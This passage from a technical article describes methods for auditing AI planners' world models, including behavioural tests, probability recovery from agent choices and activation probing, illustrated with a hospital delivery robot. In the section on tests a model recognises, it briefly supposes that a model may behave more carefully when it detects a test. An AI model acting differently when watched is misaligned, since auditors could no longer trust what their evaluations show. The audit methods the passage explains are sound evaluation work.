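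### Histories that lead to the same state

When the full rules of a domain are available, a program can generate such comparisons automatically. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a method for domains with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. It uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state if the same continuations are possible after both, and to different states if at least one continuation is possible after only one of them.

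For example, the robot might pick up a sample and stay on the ward, or pick it up and ride the lift down and back. Both histories lead to the same state, so a model that allows a delivery after one but not the other is wrong. Now suppose that in one history the robot has collected a staff card, which it needs only to ride the lift. It can drive to the lift next with or without the card, so the difference appears one step later, when it tries to ride.

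A test of single steps will miss many such differences. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of states.

Their measures therefore use longer continuations. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be two histories that lead to states *q*₁ and *q*₂. *L*_W(*q*) is the set of continuations that the real world allows from state *q*, and *L*_m(*s*) is the set that the model accepts after history *s*. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, which was 0.01 in the main tests.

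The true boundary, *B*_W, contains the shortest continuations that separate the two states, meaning that each is possible from *q*₁ but becomes impossible from *q*₂ only at its last step. *B*_m is the corresponding boundary according to the model. The two measures are

recall = |*B*_W ∩ (*L*_m(*s*₁) \ *L*_m(*s*₂))| / |*B*_W|

precision = |*B*_m ∩ (*L*_W(*q*₁) \ *L*_W(*q*₂))| / |*B*_m|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The distinction test uses both measures on pairs of different states. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so there are no real differences between them. The model scores 1 if it treats the histories alike and 0 if it accepts any continuation after the first that it rejects after the second. Because the researchers checked only a sample of continuations,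 the true compression scores could be lower than reported.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested the method on networks that had learned to give directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them as lists of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks were trained only on the routes.

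One network learned from shortest routes. Another learned from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, which imitated traffic. A third learned from random walks through the streets. All three gave valid directions for 96 to 99 per cent of new journeys, and the first found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. They did much worse on the new measures:

| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
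|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, since none of the networks was perfect.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions. They generated 6,400 journeys, and their program added a false street only when real streets could not account for the directions. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added errors to valid routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors in otherwise correct directions did not explain the false streets.

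Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which accepts exactly the legal next steps after every possible history has recovered all the rules. The usual next-turn test is much weaker. It checks only the most likely turn, so a network can pass even if it gives several illegal turns substantial probability. It also uses histories that resemble the training data. And many errors don't show up one step ahead. The third network had a perfect compression score when the researchers compared single turns, but only 0.50 when they compared longer continuations.

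### Forced detours

An incoherent map matters only if the network eventually has to rely on the parts that are wrong. To test this, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a valid way to the destination. The table shows the share of journeys that the network still completed validly when the replacement turn was random:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
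|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of journeys. The first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests it failed on most journeys where it had to leave its route even once.

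The random-walk network handled detours well, although it failed the compression test for half the states, so a poor compression score doesn't always mean that a network will fail when its route changes. The task was harder when detours replaced the chosen turn with the one to which the network gave the lowest probability, but the network still completed 93 per cent of journeys when half the turns were detours.

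The hospital could run a similar test by interrupting the planner partway through a delivery. For instance, after the robot enters the main lift, the auditor could tell the planner that the lift has stopped at the wrong floor and ask for the next steps.

### Legal moves and good moves in Othello

Training data made an even larger difference in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games:

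| Measure | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games without detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with a 1% chance of a random move at each turn | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games with a 10% chance | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Good players seldom make bad moves, so records of their games contain little evidence that bad moves are legal. A network trained on these records can represent bad moves as illegal, much as the dungeon file represented a fatal move as impossible. Training on records of successful hospital deliveries could cause the same error. If porters always chose the main lift, the records would not show whether the east lift was unavailable or just slower.

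Vafa and colleagues also adapted the measures for chatbots, whose word probabilities an auditor often can't see. They gave the models statements about where three people were sitting and asked whether a further statement could also be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement. But it treated equivalent sets of statements consistently for only 21 per cent of the states tested, and the best of the eight models did so for 53 per cent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the method needs only ordinary questions, so an auditor could describe the same situation in the hospital in two ways and ask each time whether the robot can deliver the sample.

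### Searching for a failure

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, object that these measures depend on an arbitrary probability threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a network that gives an illegal move a probability of 2 per cent counts as accepting it, even if the network would always choose a legal move. They propose searching for a legal sequence of moves after which the network chooses an illegal one. A single example proves that the rules it has learned are wrong, and the search requires no threshold.

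They trained 24 chess networks and tested them against a program that chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves. The opponent made a large difference for one network, which was trained to predict the next move in ten million random games. When it chose the moves for both sides, with any illegal moves by White corrected, it made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games. This rose to 67 per cent against an opponent that played random legal moves, and to 97 per cent against the program.

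Training on random games did not always give better results in these tests. A similar network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11 per cent of games against random moves. Stronger play may have helped, since it can end a game sooner and leave fewer chances for an error.

A hospital with a PDDL file could run the same kind of search. A program would try sequences of possible events, such as a lift closing or a porter moving a sample, and look for one that leads the planner to propose an impossible action. Finding one would show that the planner can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary work.

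### Changing the names and keeping the rules

Renaming everything in a PDDL file, as when `carrying` became `p17`, makes no difference to a classical planner. Giving a language model the renamed file can therefore show how much the model relies on familiar words. The best-known such test is Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of the block-stacking puzzle, on which early language models failed almost completely.

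When Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names in their 360 tasks, newer models lost less:

| Planner | Tasks solved with original names | With random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Familiar words helped Gemini 3.1 Pro but were mostly unnecessary. It solved only 14 fewer tasks overall with random strings than with the original names, and in one domain it solved four more, so some of the changes may be chance. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit.

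In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) varied the share of names they replaced, from none to all, in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks. The older Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 tasks with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these success rates were wide, at 52 to 80 per cent and 26 to 55 per cent. Because the tasks were the same, an auditor can learn more by counting how many changed from success to failure and how many changed from failure to success. Eleven losses and no gains would be stronger evidence that renaming hurts performance than sixteen losses and five gains, although both would produce the same totals.

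In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract problem about graphs. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large problems, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks, while in the ordinary version it produced plans for more than 100. The rewriting changed the problem's form as well as its words, and the researchers acknowledge that the unfamiliar form could explain some of the failures.

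Names chosen to mislead are much harder than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. A symbolic solver confirmed that the renamed tasks still had solutions. The table gives success rates for models that had to write the whole plan in one attempt:

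| Task and names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, original names | 83% | 93% |
| Unlock a door, random words | 73% | 57% |
| Unlock a door, misleading names | 14% | 16% |
| Blocksworld, original names | 89% | 92% |
| Blocksworld, random words | 56% | 44% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 33% | 40% |

The researchers then gave DeepSeek-R1 another simple task, going to an object, and asked it to work out the ordinary meaning of each misleading name. It recovered most of them, and it planned well once the researchers put the translated names into the task. The model could therefore interpret the rules when asked, but often failed to while planning. Both models in the table date from 2025, and the newest models may be harder to mislead.

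Relying on familiar words can help a planner. The word "blood" may lead the hospital's planner to pack a cool box. But if the hospital's rules differ from common practice, the same reliance could make the planner follow common practice instead. An auditor should also run a test that keeps the familiar words but changes a rule, such as allowing the robot to use the lift only with an empty tray.

Models have had trouble with added rules of this kind. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that on large Blocksworld problems, extra constraints cut the performance of the better DeepSeek models by more than half.

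### Facts nobody changes and tests a model recognises

Paired tests cover only the facts that the auditor thinks to change, so fifty-nine successful pairs about temperature would not show whether the planner protects a sample that shaking would ruin. The laboratory's records of rejected samples can suggest more facts to test, as can the planner's own answers about what might go wrong. Control pairs can also reveal dependences that nobody predicted. If the plan changes with the name of the ward, for example, the auditor can look for the cause.

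Writing a fact into the request also makes it easier to notice. In daily use, the storage temperature may appear only on the tube, and the lift's closure only in a maintenance log. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let models act step by step, with tools for checking the current state, the models changed the state far more often than they checked it. The best success rate on solvable tasks was 40 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when models wrote a complete plan from a full description. The auditor should therefore run some pairs with the fact placed where the robot would normally have to look for it.

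A model may also recognise the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with some of the renamed puzzles. Published questions, such as the one about the car wash, can enter later training data. A correct answer is then weaker evidence of how the model handles other hidden preconditions. A model might also behave more carefully if it detects a test. To reduce these risks, the hospital can write new pairs from recent deliveries, keep them private and mix them with ordinary requests. If the planner does worse on these than on published tests, the hospital should rely on the lower result.

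## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An auditor can use paired requests to show that a planner changes its route when the lift closes, but not to find the probability the planner assigns to the lift stalling on an ordinary day. Under strict conditions, the auditor can work out that probability from the planner's choices alone. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine the environment's transition function to within a known error. The paper also circulates under the title *General agents contain world models*.

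Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from an environment and a policy. Richens and colleagues derive the environment from the goals and the policy.

### Conditions of the theorem

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent always knows the current state, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The last condition excludes permanent damage. A lift that stalls but always restarts meets it, but a sample that spoils does not, because it can't become fresh again. Many of the outcomes that worry a hospital most therefore fall outside the theorem.

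The agent accepts goals in a formal language, built from steps such as "eventually take the lift" and "be in the laboratory at the next moment". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence, and a goal can offer alternative sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every goal of depth up to *n*,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

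*δ* measures how far the agent falls short of what is achievable. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. The original theorem also requires the agent to be deterministic.

### Finding the switching point

Suppose the hospital's lift stalls on one ride in five, and the auditor wants to recover this figure from the robot's choices. The procedure has five steps:

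1. Choose a state, an action and an outcome, such as "on the ward", "take the lift" and "the lift stalls".
2. Choose a number of rides, *N*, and a threshold, *k*.
3. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can turn left first and then make *N* rides with at most *k* stalls, or turn right first and then make *N* rides with more than *k* stalls. It returns to the ward between rides.
4. Record which way the robot turns.
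5. Raise *k* from 0 until the robot turns left. If this happens at *k*\*, estimate the probability of a stall as *k*\*/*N*.

With ten rides, the two alternatives have these chances of success:

| *k* | Turn left: at most *k* stalls | Turn right: more than *k* stalls | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 89% | Right |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | Left |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | Left |

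The best possible agent switches at *k* = 2, which gives an estimate of 2/10, the true rate. In general, the switch comes at the median number of stalls, which is always close to *N* times the probability of a stall. The auditor needs only the robot's first move, so the lift doesn't have to stall, which is an advantage when the outcome is harmful.

A less capable agent can switch at the wrong point. With *δ* = 0.1, it may choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least 90 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. The two alternatives are not that close in any row of the table, so the agent still switches at *k* = 2. With *δ* = 0.5, it could already turn left at *k* = 1, and the estimate would be 0.1.

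### The error bound

Let *p* be the true probability and *p̂* the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The proof starts from the switching point, *k*\*. Because the agent's failure rate is limited, the chance of at most *k*\* stalls and the chance of at least *k*\* stalls are both at least (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then puts *k*\* within √(*Np*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *δ*)) of the mean, *Np*. Dividing this distance by *N* bounds the error in the estimate. Each ride takes two steps of the goal and the first move takes one, so *n* = 2*N* + 1, and a depth of 50 leaves room for 24 rides.

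The table applies the bound to an agent with *δ* = 0.1:

| True probability | Maximum error at depth 50 | Error as a multiple of the probability | Depth that guarantees an error of at most half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.6 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2 | 881 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 7 | 8,881 |

### Rare hazards

The absolute error is smaller for rare outcomes, but it shrinks more slowly than the probability. At depth 50, the guarantee allows an error of 2 percentage points for a hazard with a probability of 1 per cent. To reduce that error to 0.5 percentage points, the agent would have to stay competent at goals that involve 440 lift rides.

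Richens and colleagues also show that the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* + 1/*n*, when *δ* is small and the goals are deep. This holds only if *Np*(1 − *p*) is much larger than 1. For 24 rides and a 1 per cent hazard, that quantity is 0.24, so the faster rate does not apply here.

If the lift stalls on 1 per cent of rides, the chance of 24 rides without a stall is 79 per cent, so a perfect agent turns left at *k* = 0 and the estimate is zero. An agent that wrongly assumes the lift never stalls makes exactly the same choices, so the auditor can't tell the two apart. The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its proof, because it starts at *k* = 1 and subtracts a half from *k*\*, but it would also give both agents the same estimate, 0.02. An estimate of zero from the proof's version shows only that the probability of a stall is below about 3 per cent. Even a perfect agent would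 not produce a higher estimate for this hazard until the goal covered 69 rides.

An auditor could do better by comparing the hazard with a rare event of known probability. The robot could choose between a goal that needs the lift to stall on the next ride and one that needs a fair coin to land heads seven times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. An agent with *δ* = 0.1 has to choose the likelier goal unless the two probabilities are within about 10 per cent of each other. However, the environment would have to contain something like a coin, and the auditor would need evidence that the agent is competent at goals that even the best agent achieves about once in a hundred attempts.

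### Agents with immediate goals

The method requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action must achieve, its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities, even if every choice is optimal.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If the robot chooses the main lift over the east lift, the lifts' success rates could be 98 and 90 per cent, or 10 and 5 per cent. They could also be equal, at any value from 0 to 100 per cent, because either choice would then be optimal.

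An auditor therefore can't apply the method to a system that picks one action at a time for immediate reward, however well it performs. The range of goals also matters, because a MuZero-style model can have the right values for one reward and still have false dynamics, as in the grid with impossible diagonal moves. Goals that count particular transitions allow far fewer such errors.

### Tests on small environments

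Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on records of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and measured the average error of the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
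|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance can be enough.

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned, which deeper goals can recover more precisely but can't correct. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

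The test was also favourable to the procedure, because the researchers had built an explicit model into these agents. The agents made each choice by comparing the probabilities the model gave, and the procedure had to recover the model from those choices alone.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers transition probabilities from the Q-values of agents that have no explicit model. Q-values are an agent's estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. The recovered models were accurate in several environments, even though the agents' goals fell well short of what the theory requires. But an auditor would need the Q-values as well as the choices. The method also doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, and nobody has yet tested it on very large environments.

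### Random policies and average performance

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided *δ* is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that always tossed a coin to choose between left and right would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would carry no information.

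The new bound is weaker. With *L* = ln(2(1 − *δ*)/(1 − 2*δ*)), it is

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*.

For 24 rides and *δ* = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.19 for a probability of 0.5. For a hazard with a probability of 0.01, the error can reach 0.09, nine times the probability itself.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original either-or goal for 24 rides, written out in full, lists all 16.8 million possible sequences of stalls and successful rides. The simpler version has only two alternatives, such as "the lift stalls on one ride" and "the lift runs 24 times without stalling". With deterministic agents, its error shrinks as log *n*/*n*, faster than the original bound. But it is no better for rare hazards, and still estimates a 1 per cent hazard as zero until the goals cover about 460 rides.

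*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different condition by requiring the agent to perform well only on average over the test goals, which is closer to what an auditor can measure. But the resulting bound limits only the average error over all transitions, and longer goals cannot bring that bound below the agent's average shortfall. The robot's six-state world has 108 transition probabilities, so even with an average error below 0.01, the recovered probability of one outcome of a lift ride could be wrong by 0.5.

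For a known hazard, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) is more useful. Because agents are better at some tasks than others, it gives a separate guarantee for each transition, based on the agent's performance at goals that concern that transition. The hospital could then test the robot only on goals about lift stalls.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent can't observe everything. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent, and calls this counterintuitive. It holds because the goals have no deadline, so the robot can wander at random until it has taken the lift often enough. It only has to know at the start which alternative is more likely. The goals also refer to the true state, so the robot can achieve one without ever knowing that it has.

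Suppose the robot has no thermometer. To do well at goals about how many samples actually arrive warm, it has to model how often samples warm up. If the goals refer only to what its sensors record, it can be optimal without modeling temperature at all. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the goals rewarded speed, as a hospital's would.

Nayebi works with tests on observations and reaches a weaker conclusion. An agent that does well on these tests must remember whatever helps it predict future observations, but the true transition function may remain unknown because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the auditor can restart the environment and test the agent repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal for a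 rich enough set of goals must encode a model of how its observations change.

### A list of states and a choice of goals

An auditor needs a list of states before using any of these methods. The procedure fills in probabilities for the listed states but cannot add new ones. If the list leaves out temperature, the recovered model will too, and the results will not show that it is missing. Nayebi makes the same point about agents, writing that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". The list also has to include the time of day, because a lift that needs a staff card after eight does not have fixed transition probabilities if the time is left out.

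The number of questions grows quickly with the size of the world. For the six-state world, the auditor can find each of the 108 switching points with about five questions by repeatedly halving the range of *k*, or about 540 questions in all. With five samples and ten places, there are about 2.6 trillion pairs of states for each action. The PDDL file covers them with three definitions, but the recovery procedure treats each transition separately.

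The auditor must also be able to set any goal. A MuZero-style robot trained on one delivery reward cannot accept a request for at least three stalls. A language model can read such a request, but it may not treat the two alternatives neutrally. If its training discourages it from causing damage, it might turn left every time, and the auditor would mistake its caution for a belief that the lift is reliable.

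Nayebi shows that even an exact transition function generally can't determine what would have happened under a different action, because transition probabilities don't specify how the outcomes of different actions on the same occasion are related. For example, if a sample spoils in the main lift, the hospital generally can't use the transition function to tell whether that sample would have survived in the east lift.

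An agent's choices may not reveal what causes what within a state. If a lift's lights fail whenever it stalls, the recovered model may not show which fault causes the other. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent therefore needs to know more to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

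### The environment's model or the agent's

The theorem recovers the real environment's probabilities, but an auditor wants to know the planner's assumptions, which may be false. According to Richens and colleagues, if the auditor assumes that the agent is nearly optimal under its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, with the same error bound.

This version suits an audit better, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it. Suppose the robot turns left at *k* = 0 in the ten-ride test, although the maintenance log shows a stall on one ride in five. The robot may believe that the lift is reliable, or it may have failed to work out which goal was easier. To find out which, the auditor could set the same kind of goal for an event whose probability is given in the request, such as rolling a six. If the robot switches at the right point there, its arithmetic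 is probably sound, and the mistake is more likely about the lift.

Richens and colleagues see the result as useful for safety because the recovered model becomes more accurate as agents become more capable at long tasks, which is when people most need to check them. They acknowledge that the procedure can underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent that has an accurate model but plans poorly may make bad choices, and the recovered model would then be wrong.

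The theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its knowledge. A robot that had memorised the right first move for every goal would make the same choices as one that calculated the chance of a stall each time, and the auditor would recover the same model from both. To find out whether the robot uses anything like that model, the auditor needs evidence from inside the network.

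## Looking for a world model inside a network's activations

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers from its input, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. An auditor who has the network's weights can record the activations and search them for the facts that a PDDL file would contain. The auditor first trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a chosen fact, such as whether the robot's tray is full. The auditor then changes the activations until the probe's prediction changes, and checks whether the robot acts as if the fact had changed.

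### Reading a fact and then changing it

The simplest kind of probe is linear. It takes a weighted sum of the activations *h* and converts it into a probability:

P(the tray is full) = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*).

The probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, but this example uses two. If *h* = (0.2, 1.5), *w* = (−1, 2) and *b* = −1, the sum is 1.8 and the probability is 86 per cent. To change the probe's prediction to an empty tray, the auditor subtracts a multiple of *w* from *h*. Subtracting 0.6*w* gives *h* = (0.8, 0.3), a sum of −1.2 and a probability of 23 per cent.

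The network then continues its computation from the altered numbers. If it sent the robot to the lift because the tray was full, it should now select picking up a sample instead.

Finding a fact with a probe doesn't show that the planner uses it, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. If the tray is in the robot camera's view, any layer that preserves most of the image will also preserve information about the tube. A probe can find the tube there even if the planner's output depends only on the time since the last stop. A probe can also learn to compute the fact itself from whatever the activations preserve of the input. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

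### The board in an Othello network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known use of both steps. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, such as "A4", and trained it to predict the next one. The network was given no rules and no indication that there was a board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It had not simply memorised games, since a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

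They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Probe | Lowest error, network with random weights | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (a small network) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Even with random weights, the activations preserve enough about the moves for a probe to get roughly three-quarters of the squares right. Training therefore added little to the linear probe's score, which was about 80 per cent on the trained network. An auditor who saw only that score might think the probe had found a world model.

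For the second step, the researchers adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different colour. They had to do this in successive layers because the next layer could undo the change. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, these predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorised sequences of moves.

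The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it was. A linear probe's accuracy on the same network rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent, and adding the probe's weights to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method had. A failed probe therefore shows only that the activations don't hold the fact in the form the auditor tried.

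Nanda and colleagues also found that the network records which discs the latest move turned over. This record is the closest thing in the network to a PDDL effect. Removing it for one disc reduced the errors on the corresponding board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the record accounted for much but not all of the network's behaviour.

The network's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions either. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Altering the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules. In a second network, trained on championship games, the nonlinear probes were wrong about at least 9 per cent of squares, which fits that network's poor results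 in Vafa and colleagues' behavioural tests.

### Plans in an agent without a model

The Othello network predicts legal moves but doesn't try to win. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies the two steps to an agent with a goal. The agent plays Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It is "model-free", meaning that its design, unlike MuZero's, has no separate part for predicting the next state. Some pushes in Sokoban are irreversible and leave the puzzle unsolvable, so Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, but probing can still be used.

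The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent two things about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will do so next.

The labels came from what the agent did later. Each probe had only 160 weights and read the 32 activations for one square. These probes predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board itself, so the agent's network had already done most of the computation needed to predict them.

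The researchers drew the predictions for every square as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes predicted its moves more accurately, as one would expect if the agent was still searching during the wait. In some examples, the agent dropped an impossible route for a longer one that worked. This suggests that it evaluates its plans, but the researchers selected these examples by inspection.

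To test whether the agent used these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations at the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random numbers of similar size in place of the probe's weights.

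| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes succeeded surprisingly often and their results varied widely, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. Using the probe weights worked much better, especially in the third layer, so the agent's behaviour depends on these representations.

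A hospital with a robot of this kind could see that the robot was about to take the main lift and make it take the east lift instead. But the auditor would be reading a plan and its expected results, not the rules behind them. For example, a box can't move if there is a wall behind it. The agent's plans mostly respect that precondition, but neither concept shows where the precondition is in the network or how general it is.

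### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one word or fragment at a time, so it isn't obvious that it prepares for later text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for such preparation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing. This method breaks the activations into features, each usually active for one recognisable concept, and traces how they affect one another. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes became active at the end of the first line. Suppressing those features there and activating features for another word changed the ending of the second line. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

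Later studies suggest that this ability is widespread but limited. *What's the Plan?* used simpler techniques to change rhymes and answers in many models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

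For comparison, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict later words from activations in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, these probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so a probe that can predict a distant rhyme has detected information specific to the poem.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar evidence for a model that acts. A probe on GPT-OSS-20B predicted the agent's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned in writing, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Guessing would score 25 per cent. For sequences of more than about five moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, so the best activations to probe for a plan depend on how many moves ahead the auditor wants to predict.

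### Words that a model is ready to say

Every probe described so far needs an auditor to name the fact in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, describes a method that doesn't. For each layer *ℓ*, it averages the effect of a small change in the activations on the final layer, at the same position and later ones, over 1,000 prompts:

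*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ].

The Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's activations by *J*ₗ and then by the matrix that the network uses to choose its output. This gives a score for every token in the network's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations make the network more likely to output, now or later.

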